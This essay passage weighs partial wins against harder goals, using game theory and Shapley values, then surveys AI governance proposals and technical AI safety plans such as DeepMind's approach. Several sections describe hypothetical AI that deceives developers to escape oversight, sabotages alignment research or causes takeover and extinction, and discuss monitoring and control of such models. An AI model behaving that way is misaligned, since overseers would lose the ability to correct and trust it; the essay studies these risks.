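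By 1944 progress was too slow. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory designing the bomb, suggested adding a method called thermal diffusion, which the project's leaders had earlier passed over. It could enrich uranium only slightly, so it could not replace Y-12, but it could supply Y-12 with better raw material. Y-12's machines could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so raising the share of uranium-235 in it by a fifth would raise their output by roughly a fifth.

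In 1945 the uranium enrichment plants ran in series. The new thermal diffusion plant, S-50, raised the share of uranium-235 to just under 0.9%, K-25 eventually raised it above 20%, and Y-12 raised it above 80%. S-50 contributed to the sequence, but it would have seemed worthless if judged by whether it could produce a bomb's uranium alone. It would also have been wrong to treat the sequence as a strict chain, because Y-12 could run on natural uranium, though more slowly.

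Whether two contributions are complements or substitutes can depend on how people decide to connect them. A funder who drops all the rival methods as soon as one takes the lead loses the chance to combine them later. But the Manhattan Project had about 2 billion dollars and was in a great hurry, so it could afford full-size plants where Nelson would normally have advised cheap prototypes. Most funders cannot afford to keep funding rival methods because they might later fit together.

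### Waiting for other people

When several people contribute separately, each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose two villages lie behind the same dyke, and each is responsible for half of it. A village can raise its half for 4 million euros. If both do, each gains protection worth 10 million, but if only one does, the flood comes in through the other half. The table shows what each village gains in millions of euros, with the row village first.

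| | Neighbour raises its half | Neighbour does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Village raises its half | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| Village does nothing | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Both villages would prefer that they both raise their halves of the dyke. But if a village thinks its neighbour has probability p of raising its half, the expected value of raising its own is 10p − 4, so it should act only if p is above 40%.

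With more villages, a little doubt about each can stop them all from acting. Suppose there are ten, each responsible for a tenth of the dyke at the same cost, and each thinks every neighbour is 90% likely to act. The chance that all nine neighbours will act is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which is just too low to justify acting. If each village reasons like this, none acts, even though all would gain if they all did. By objecting that their own part doesn't matter without the others', the villages in this game can cause the failure they predict. The pledges described for the footbridge solve this, because nobody pays unless everyone does.

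The villages might instead need a flood siren, and one siren is loud enough for both. It costs 4 million euros and is again worth 10 million to each village.

| | Neighbour buys a siren | Neighbour does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Village buys a siren | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| Village does nothing | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

This is a volunteer's dilemma. Each village wants a siren but would rather the other paid. If they cannot communicate and both follow the same strategy, the stable strategy is to buy with probability 60%. They then have a 16% chance of no siren and a 36% chance of two. With ten villages, each would buy with only about 10% probability, and the chance of no siren would rise to 36%.

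The two villages can still fail to coordinate when they share a goal. If each counts the other's gains and costs as its own, the stable probability that each buys a siren rises to 80%. The chance that neither buys one falls to 4%, but the chance that both do rises to 64%. People in a movement with common aims may therefore have less to fear from free riding than from duplicating each other's work, and they can prevent both by talking to each other.

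Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) extended these two cases to amounts of effort put into public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, as when a dyke protects only up to the height of its lowest section, and under his best-shot rule it is the largest, as when many laboratories seek one cure. He concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because any one person's low contribution can limit what everyone gets, and undersupply best-shot goods more.

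Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. But larger groups that choose at the same time can do very badly under the weakest-link rule, as John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in 1990 with 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. Each student repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. They would each earn $1.30 a round if they all chose 7, and $0.70 if they all chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 would earn only $0.10.

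By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1, and the lowest number in every group was 1. When the researchers put students in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed such patterns to uncertainty about other people's choices. The experiment shows that a shared interest in success is not enough to ensure it, but it is a poor guide to how often an organised community will fail, because the students could not talk or make binding promises.

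Acting first and in public can help with a dyke. Once one village has raised its half, the other gains 6 million euros by following. Going first can hurt with a siren, because a village that publicly refuses to buy one leaves its neighbour to pay. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) considers milder versions of both rules, called weaker-link and better-shot, in which the other contributions still count for something. It finds that suitable institutions increase cooperation in both.

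### Dividing the credit

After both villages have raised the dyke, each can truthfully say that there would have been no protection without its work. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have 1,000 dollars each. A project that needs both gifts would do 15 units of good. A person's counterfactual impact is the value of the outcome minus what it would have been without that person. Alice and Bob therefore each have an impact of 15, and the total of 30 is twice the good they did together.

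The opposite happens when either person alone would have been enough. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. If the world would have lost nothing had only one of them done so, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the invention was valuable.

Contributors' Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always add up to the total. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount their arrival adds when contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of Alice and Bob arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 15, so each gets an average of 7.5. Newton and Leibniz also get half each, because whoever arrives first adds everything.

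With three contributors, the shares may be unequal. Suppose an organisation has one job worth 100 units of good and two equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do. In four of the six orders, the organisation arrives after at least one applicant and gets the credit. Each applicant gets the credit in one order, when the organisation comes first and that applicant second. The organisation's Shapley value is therefore about 67, and each applicant's is about 17.

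Sempere suggests that people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. He imagines twenty people who can either join a project that needs all of them and does 100 units of good, or work separately and do 10 units each, 200 in total. Someone who expects the other nineteen to join sees a counterfactual impact of 100 from joining and 10 from working alone, so all twenty may join. Each person's Shapley value is 5 for joining and 10 for working alone, so people maximising it would work separately and do more good.

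But if one person leaves while the other nineteen stay, the total still falls from 100 to 10. The twenty need to decide together, and to do that they only have to compare 100 with 200.

For an individual decision, maximising the Shapley value can do harm. Suppose a donor could give 5,000 dollars to a project that saves three lives but that another donor is 99.9% likely to fund anyway, or to a project that saves one life and has no other donor. If both donors pay for the first project, each has a Shapley value of 1.5 lives, which is more than the 1 life from the second. But the donor should choose by marginal value, because giving to the first project raises the expected number of lives saved by only 0.003, while giving to the second raises it by 1.

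Shapley values are better suited to dividing a prize, a bill or the praise for finished work, where the shares have to add up. Even then, the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of these vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000.

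## How does the choice divide people on AI policy?

In AI policy, the harder step is usually an international agreement to halt or slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every strategically important activity. The partial wins are laws, standards and promises that cover one country or a few companies. Some people think these measures hardly matter without an international agreement, while others would want them even if they knew no agreement was coming.

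### The case that only a halt is enough

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, states the book's conclusion. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. They also argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, whichever company or country built it.

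Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction fits sequential reasoning. *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* explains that people who consider a certain outcome necessary will regard a policy with no chance of reaching it as "unhelpful at best and counterproductive at worst". But the answer to Yudkowsky's question wouldn't show how much a smaller policy would lower the risk, so two people can agree that only a treaty would be sufficient and still disagree about whether a state law is worth passing.

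In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People would keep access to today's AI. Because the countries don't trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on checking that they comply. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

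A commenter on the bridge and wall post separated the chance that nobody builds superintelligence from the chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, if somebody does. In a simplified version, call these h and m. If a misaligned superintelligence always causes a catastrophe and nothing else does, then

chance of avoiding catastrophe = h + (1 − h)(1 − m)

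As the commenter understands MIRI, m is close to 100% under almost any rules, so people should concentrate on raising h.

Suppose h is 5% and m is 99%. Raising h by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and lowering m by one point adds 0.95, so the two improvements are worth almost the same even to someone this pessimistic. A high m doesn't by itself make smaller measures worthless, because they still help if they can lower m or raise h.

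A law that makes companies publish safety plans and hire auditors is therefore nearly worthless if these claims are all true:

- Somebody will build superintelligence soon unless governments prevent it.
- Companies that obey the law will be about as likely to lose control of it as companies that don't.
- Losing control would mean extinction, so nothing else the law achieved would matter for long.
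- The law doesn't make a treaty more likely.

### Scenarios without a treaty

Anyone who doubts one of these claims can describe a scenario in which a smaller measure helps without a treaty. For example, alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, might be solvable but easy to get wrong in a hurry. Outside auditors could then prevent a disaster by catching a company that had skipped its own tests. If AI progress is slow, safety standards like the ones Bailey works on will have time to mature, as they did in aviation.

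The worst harm of the next decade might also come from people who use ordinary AI to make weapons or attack computer systems. Supporters of a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 mainly cited dangers of this kind. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the law's state House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said AI had already inspired a mass shooting and helped someone attack a water utility. He compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them. Mary Edly-Allen, the state Senate sponsor, said legislators were not willing to wait for Congress.

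Some measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. Stopping companies from releasing models that anyone can copy might help contain a superintelligence, but it would leave more power with a few companies. If AI develops like earlier technologies, that concentration could be the greater danger. Rules that make companies disclose what they are doing are easier to support because they are useful in both scenarios.

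People should weigh these scenarios by how likely they are. Someone who is 80% sure that all four claims are true should value an audit law at about a fifth of what it would be worth if at least one were false. That may still be too little to justify the effort, if the same people could work on a treaty instead.

### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole. They rated each response on four risks: losing control of AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or a permanent dictatorship.

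| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An Off Switch is the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere. A Halt is a decision to use it, perhaps for decades, while researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe. This works only if enough countries agree, can track the specialised chips used in AI training, and keep to the agreement when their governments change. Barnett and Scher concede that all this would be difficult to set up and would delay the benefits of AI. They also don't consider it a complete strategy and largely leave open how development would resume.

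In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, any one of which would defeat the project:

1. The United States loses its lead.
2. Dangerous AI spreads to terrorists or hostile states.
3. The race leads to war or sabotage.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or ideas.
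5. The AI is misaligned.
6. The AI doesn't give a decisive advantage, for example because it can't overcome nuclear deterrence.
7. Leaders use the AI to seize power, or politics prevents them from using it at all.

If each of the seven failures had an independent 20% chance of happening, the project would succeed only 21% of the time. Barnett and Scher give no such figures, and the failures are probably not independent. But sequential reasoning still suits this case, because the project has to avoid all seven.

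Light-Touch is close to current American practice, in which private companies develop AI under few rules. Barnett and Scher see three ways it might end well. One side could gain a big enough lead to impose terms on everyone else, defensive technology could stay ahead of new weapons, or countries could monitor one another's projects while they all develop AI slowly. Barnett and Scher think all three require alignment to be fairly easy.

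In Threat of Sabotage, each great power holds back its rivals by threatening to disrupt any AI project that gets too far. Governments must therefore be able to monitor foreign projects and stop them before they produce a decisive advantage. The projects need security that keeps terrorists out but that rival governments can still get past.

Barnett and Scher prefer Off Switch and Halt because they think it is the best way to avoid losing control of AI. They say they chose this focus by considering how likely each scenario is and how much their work could reduce the risk in it. This is portfolio reasoning, and it leads them to a very demanding policy.

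For example, suppose a donor can pay for research on tracking chips, which would raise the chance of a Halt by one percentage point and lower the chance of Light-Touch by the same amount. The same money could instead help pass an audit law, which would raise the chance of a good outcome by one point if Light-Touch continues. Light-Touch has a 60% chance of continuing, so the law would raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.6 points.

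A donor who thinks alignment is very hard might expect a good outcome 80% of the time after a Halt but only 10% of the time under Light-Touch. The chip research is then worth 1% of the 70-point difference, or 0.7 points, and is the better choice. Another donor, who thinks alignment is fairly easy, might put the figures at 85% and 80%. The research is then worth only 0.05 points, and the law is much better. Both donors reason by portfolio, and neither thinks the law is worthless.

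The comparison in Barnett and Scher's table has a weakness, though. The ratings assume the world is already in each scenario, so the Halt's low risks depend on a treaty that holds. Governments can only attempt a treaty, and it might collapse or drive some projects into hiding. If the chip research raised the chance of a lasting Halt by only half a percentage point, even the pessimistic donor should prefer the law. Barnett and Scher recognise that the precedents for such a treaty are imperfect. The Montreal Protocol and the ban on biological weapons restricted technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to businesses and armies.

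They therefore ask governments to build the Off Switch now and decide about a Halt later. The same infrastructure could help against terrorists even if nobody ever ordered a Halt. They also suggest that export controls and transparency rules could make it easier to move from Light-Touch to an Off Switch. Because they advocate a Halt, they are less enthusiastic about work that only makes the other scenarios safer, but they do call some of it useful.

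### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a proposal known as Plan A, also depends on a treaty. It comes from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Plan A, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means each could destroy the others' computing power.

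ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news article, outlines the timetable. In 2029, the United States and China agree to pause developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join by 2030. AI then stays at the level of the best human experts while researchers work out how to align it reliably. Governments begin to relax the limits in 2040.

Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the plan, wants superintelligence to be developed over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

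Plan A and the Halt both require a treaty, but they are based on different views of the dangers. Barnett and Scher, who proposed the Halt, think that the spread of AI capabilities makes a coordinated pause harder. Plan A would spread them deliberately so that no company or country gains too much power.

In their post announcing Plan A, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. Kokotajlo's answer to people who doubt that governments will agree in time is that he expects a US president to panic about AI one day, and hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian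 report that cites the Washington Post.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a moment while a deal could still help, and that having a detailed plan ready would raise the chance of a deal at that moment from 10% to 20%. The plan would raise the overall chance of a deal from 2% to 4%. That could be well worth the work, even though a deal would remain unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, has separately outlined plans for scenarios with less political will.

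In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) criticises rival proposals for staying abstract so that they fit many possible futures. He thinks this hides trade-offs and contradictions that working through even one future in detail would reveal. The criticism matters for portfolio reasoning, since a policy can seem to do well in many scenarios only because nobody has examined it closely in any of them. A detailed scenario like Plan A instead invites the conjunction fallacy, because added details can make it seem more likely when they can only make it less likely.

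Some critics reject the plan's premise. Semafor reports criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Other readers think the plan assumes an unusually wise American government, or fear that officials with the power to limit AI everywhere would abuse that power. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is friendlier but describes the plan as a wish list.

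One sceptical reader offered to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%. Someone who expects AI to improve very rapidly would worry that these signs will come too late, but the commitment at least shows what evidence would change the sceptic's mind.

Parts of Plan A might be worth adopting without the treaty. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal, but its title refers to the proposal to make research public. Its subtitle suggests that people could learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. One country could start requiring this openness on its own, although Kokotajlo expects companies to dislike it, and the country's rivals could read the results.

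### Illinois's audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that it covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and independent auditors must check every year whether they comply. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger.

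California and New York had passed similar laws in late 2025, but Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits. Legislators estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so companies may end up following the same rules nationwide. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Pritzker said Congress should pass similar legislation, so even he presented the state law partly as a substitute for a better, federal one.

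Supporters of a Halt can fairly object that these duties don't limit how capable a company's models can be. However, the law could make a treaty more likely. Companies must report when a model, outside a controlled test, deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Barnett and Scher hope that events like this will be warning shots that persuade governments to halt AI development, and the law would help the authorities hear about them.

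By early December 2026, the law had not yet been tested. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the law's ban on false statements takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits, safety plans and incident reports begin only in 2028. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the audits would have about two years to help.

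### A federal bill that safety groups rejected

Some partial wins require concessions. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and give more money to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development.

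Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. In Leicht's account, they believe they will get a better deal if they wait. They have also formed a broad alliance with groups such as labour unions and child safety campaigners, most of whom would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on AI safety. The safety groups weren't saying that the bill was useless without a harder step.

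Whether to hold out depends on the chance of getting that better deal. Suppose a strong federal law would be worth 100, this bill 40 and the existing state laws 20. If accepting the bill would rule out a strong law later, the groups should hold out when the chance p of a strong law satisfies

100p + 20(1 − p) > 40

They should therefore refuse if p is above 25%. If there would still be a 10% chance of strengthening the bill after it passed, they should refuse only if p is above 32.5%. A law counts only if it arrives before superintelligence does, so people who expect superintelligence by 2030 have less reason to wait than people who expect it in 2050.

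Leicht liked the draft, although he thought it would probably never have passed. He worries more that the reaction will deter other politicians from proposing compromises. He argues that a single organisation has to bet on one strategy, but the movement as a whole should make many uncorrelated bets. In an earlier essay, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he gives an example of correlated failure. Some groups campaigned hard for SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and its defeat damaged most AI safety organisations because outsiders saw them as one movement.

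### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results.

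Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm adds that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the commitments are. The accord also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

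The accord might still do some good without a treaty or a new law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require them. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim" to hold the first board reviews. None of these deadlines had passed at the time of the meeting with US officials.

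A voluntary promise is least reliable when a company is racing a competitor, which is also when an audit would be most valuable. An estimate of the accord's value should therefore use the chance that companies keep their word under that pressure, which is probably lower than in a quiet year.

The accord could also make stronger rules more or less likely. Officials who oppose regulation can now say that companies are already policing themselves. But if the auditors find serious problems and the companies publish them, legislators will have better evidence for a binding law. The government's response to a missed deadline would be informative, since officials might do nothing or might decide that promises aren't enough.

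### Disagreements about facts and about reasoning

Much of this dispute would continue even if everybody reasoned by portfolio, because people disagree about the facts. Barnett and Scher think that aligning advanced AI may take decades. Plan A puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–30%, according to ITmedia. On that estimate, people survive in most futures, and it matters a great deal who holds power afterwards. Measures that spread power are therefore more valuable to someone who accepts it than to someone who expects extinction by default.

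People also disagree about how likely a treaty is. As with the mosquito repellent, the harm a partial win can do by delaying the harder step is smaller if that step was unlikely anyway. For the donor who expects a good outcome 80% of the time after a Halt and 10% of the time otherwise, an audit law worth 0.6 points does net harm only if it lowers the chance of a Halt by more than 0.6/70, or about 0.86 percentage points. A fall from 30% to 29% would be enough, but if the chance is only 1% to begin with, the law would have to remove almost all of it.

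Whether weak rules delay strong ones is harder to settle. The research on climate policy found that some partial wins crowded out a harder step and others prepared the way for one. It is also very hard to predict how a modest request today will change what voters accept in three years. The terms of a measure are better evidence. The Illinois law doesn't stop anyone from adopting stricter rules, whereas the federal bill would have stopped states from doing so in many cases.

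The remaining disagreement is about reasoning. To distinguish it from a factual one, one can ask anyone who calls the Illinois law worthless what annual audits would be worth if everyone knew that no treaty was coming. A critic who says "nothing, because audits wouldn't be enough" is reasoning badly. Another might say that an auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, but not whether its AI has dangerous goals. Barnett and Scher hold a similar view, since they think nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI's motives, even in principle. That is a factual claim, and technical research could show it to be wrong.

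## How does the choice divide people on technical AI safety work?

In technical AI safety work, the harder step is usually finding an alignment method that keeps working on AI far more capable than the people who supervise it. The partial wins include tests that catch some dangerous models, tools that show part of what goes on inside a model, and safeguards that work only while AI is about as capable as a human expert. Some researchers think these wins lower the risk even if nobody finds the harder method. Others worry that the field is pursuing these wins instead of looking for that method.

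### A playbook or a plan

In 2023, Karnofsky wrote *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* for people who asked him what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe. He used "plan" for situations where people will almost certainly fail by default and have to reach several goals to succeed, such as starting a company. He preferred to think in terms of a playbook, a set of measures that might each be useful, where people can try several and do more of whatever works.

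He listed four kinds of measure and described what a small and a large success would look like.

| Measure | Small success | Large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate feedback in training, or one convincing demonstration of a deceptive model | A cheap method that works far beyond human ability |
| Standards and monitoring | A loose voluntary standard that several leading companies adopt | Governments copy the standard into law and enforce it abroad |
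| A careful AI company | Profits that pay for safety work, and practices that other companies copy | A lead of several months to use for automated safety research |
| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes slow and unreliable | Possibly an environment that can contain misaligned AI, though this is far-fetched |

Karnofsky chose measures that each help even if people badly neglect the others. The measures also reinforce one another. For example, demonstrating that a model was hiding its aims would strengthen the case for standards, and strict standards would create a large financial reward for anyone who found a good alignment method.

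Some of the measures could do harm. Standards might slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky thought helping an AI company had the greatest potential for harm, because outsiders can't easily tell whether to trust its leaders. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic.

Since 2023, companies have made voluntary commitments such as the White House accord, and Illinois has passed its audit law. The international enforcement Karnofsky imagined has not followed.

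Whether a playbook is enough depends largely on how likely humanity is to avoid catastrophe without it. Karnofsky thought humanity had a real chance of doing so even if the research fields devoted to the danger hardly grew. A measure that doubles the odds of avoiding catastrophe adds 13 percentage points to a 20% chance but almost nothing to a tiny one, as on Yudkowsky's S-shaped curve. Karnofsky knew that people with much lower estimates felt they needed a plan, and he asked them to say which of his steps they rejected.

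### The hard part of alignment

Soares had already argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most alignment researchers were not working on the problem he expected to be fatal. He expected AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but after human knowledge grew rapidly, people invented birth control. An AI might likewise do what its developers wanted throughout training and then pursue something else once its abilities suddenly broadened.

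Soares asked how more than ten proposals would deal with this turn. He presented most of them as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their ideas. One proposal was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares saw no reason for truthfulness to survive the turn better than any other trait. Another was to train a second system to report what the main one knows. He thought the second system would either stop understanding the main one or go through the same change and become just as hard to trust.

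This resembles the objection Levin kept hearing, but Soares did not call other work worthless. He wanted more research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and thought it would help even if it fell well short of solving the hard part. He also said solving the hard part was necessary but not sufficient, and he supported work on other real problems. He objected to how the field as a whole divided its effort, and compared it to a field of pandemic preparedness that spent most of its effort on getting people to eat healthier food.

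Soares even accepted a portfolio argument. He doubted that any of the agendas he liked would succeed, but said he would think the odds might be favourable if there were a hundred fairly uncorrelated ones. If each agenda had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 63% with a hundred agendas, but only about 5% with five.

He has since put more weight on stopping the development of superintelligence, as in his 2025 book with Yudkowsky.

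A sharp left turn is hard to test for in advance. Soares said his view did not predict much more warning than people already had. Suppose well-behaved models are 95% likely if no turn is coming and 90% likely if one is. Seeing them then multiplies the odds that no turn is coming by less than 1.06, which would move a person from even odds to about 51%.

### Eight conditions for Google DeepMind's approach

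Google DeepMind relies on a different expectation about how AI will develop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. They plan for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

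Their approach has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The developers try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge its work. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. In case the training fails, the developers also restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a spy.

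*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 post, calls this the best plan from a leading AI company that its author knows of, but objects that it needs too many things to go right. The author started the post a year earlier and wasn't sure whether companies had changed their plans since. It lists eight conditions:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
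2. There is enough time to develop safeguards after new capabilities appear.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or don't need it to be aligned.
6. Google will use enough computing power for alignment research instead of something more profitable.
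7. AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human existence.
8. AI can solve alignment without being superintelligent.

The post gives no probabilities. If the conditions are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

However, Shah and colleagues don't need all eight in the form the post gives them. They do need AI progress to avoid large jumps, because they think a single leap from chatbots to AI that could replace all human work would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. Progress can still be fast or uneven over time, as long as safety research keeps up. They allow for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and would then use AI to speed up safety research too.

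The two conditions about identifying dangerous capabilities matter most for misuse. DeepMind adds safeguards against misuse only after it finds that a model has a dangerous capability, so a test that missed one could leave the model unprotected. But DeepMind doesn't have to know exactly where the danger begins. Setting the threshold too low is a much smaller problem than setting it too high, because it means spending money on unnecessary safeguards.

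The last four conditions are about bootstrapping, or using AI to align more capable AI. Shah and colleagues describe automated research as a way to speed up alignment work, not as its main aim, so they may not need bootstrapping for the AI they plan for unless progress becomes too fast for human researchers. If each of the other four conditions is 90% likely, there is a 66% chance that all four hold. Extending the approach to superintelligence probably requires bootstrapping, since Shah and colleagues expect it to be a key part of safety by then.

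In one respect, Shah and colleagues are less flexible than the post suggests. The fifth condition allows a misaligned AI to do alignment research if people can supervise it, but they think that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. A misaligned model could sabotage research that is hard to check, and even if monitoring prevented serious harm, the model might not try its best to align the next one.

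The consequences of a false assumption also matter. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building AI by roughly today's methods. If those methods stop producing more capable AI, much of DeepMind's safety research will lose its relevance, but much of the danger will also disappear. If a new method replaces them, DeepMind will have to rethink its approach while the danger keeps growing.

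The conditions are probably not independent either. Gradual progress, for example, makes it more likely that there will be time to develop safeguards. If the first condition is 90% likely and each of the others is 97% likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all eight hold is 73%. As with Silver's six stages for Trump, the answer depends heavily on how many stages one counts and whether one allows for dependence between them.

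### Measures that work under different conditions

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends combining measures that depend on different conditions. For example, measure X might need condition A, measure Y condition B, and measure Z condition C, with each working whether or not the other conditions hold. If each condition is independently 50% likely, at least one measure will work 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a plan that needs all three conditions.

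The post credits DeepMind's two lines of defence with some of this breadth and calls Barnett and Scher's comparison of four scenarios the broadest published plan. Its author wants companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. Governments could require this by giving companies a list of scenarios to plan for, such as AI progress at different speeds. The author suggests focusing on the paths to success that need the fewest conditions, but admits that what matters is the joint probability of those conditions.

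One reader suggested writing stories about AI systems that behave well and giving those stories extra weight in training, which would take little effort and not interfere with other measures. The reader thought this was unlikely to have a large effect, but that many such measures together might. Another reader doubted that a breadth-first plan could exist. This reader argued that nothing would save us if a few hours of training could make an AI wildly superhuman without warning, and that otherwise people would need a chain of AI systems in which each one reliably aligned its successor.

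If the second reader is right, X, Y and Z all depend on the same condition, that such a chain of AI systems can work. If there is a 60% chance that it can, the combined plan's chance of success is 60% of 87.5%, or about 53%. Adding a fourth measure that also needs the chain could never raise the plan's chance of success above 60%.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

A company's technical options also depend on how much time and money other people are willing to give up for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans for different levels of political will.

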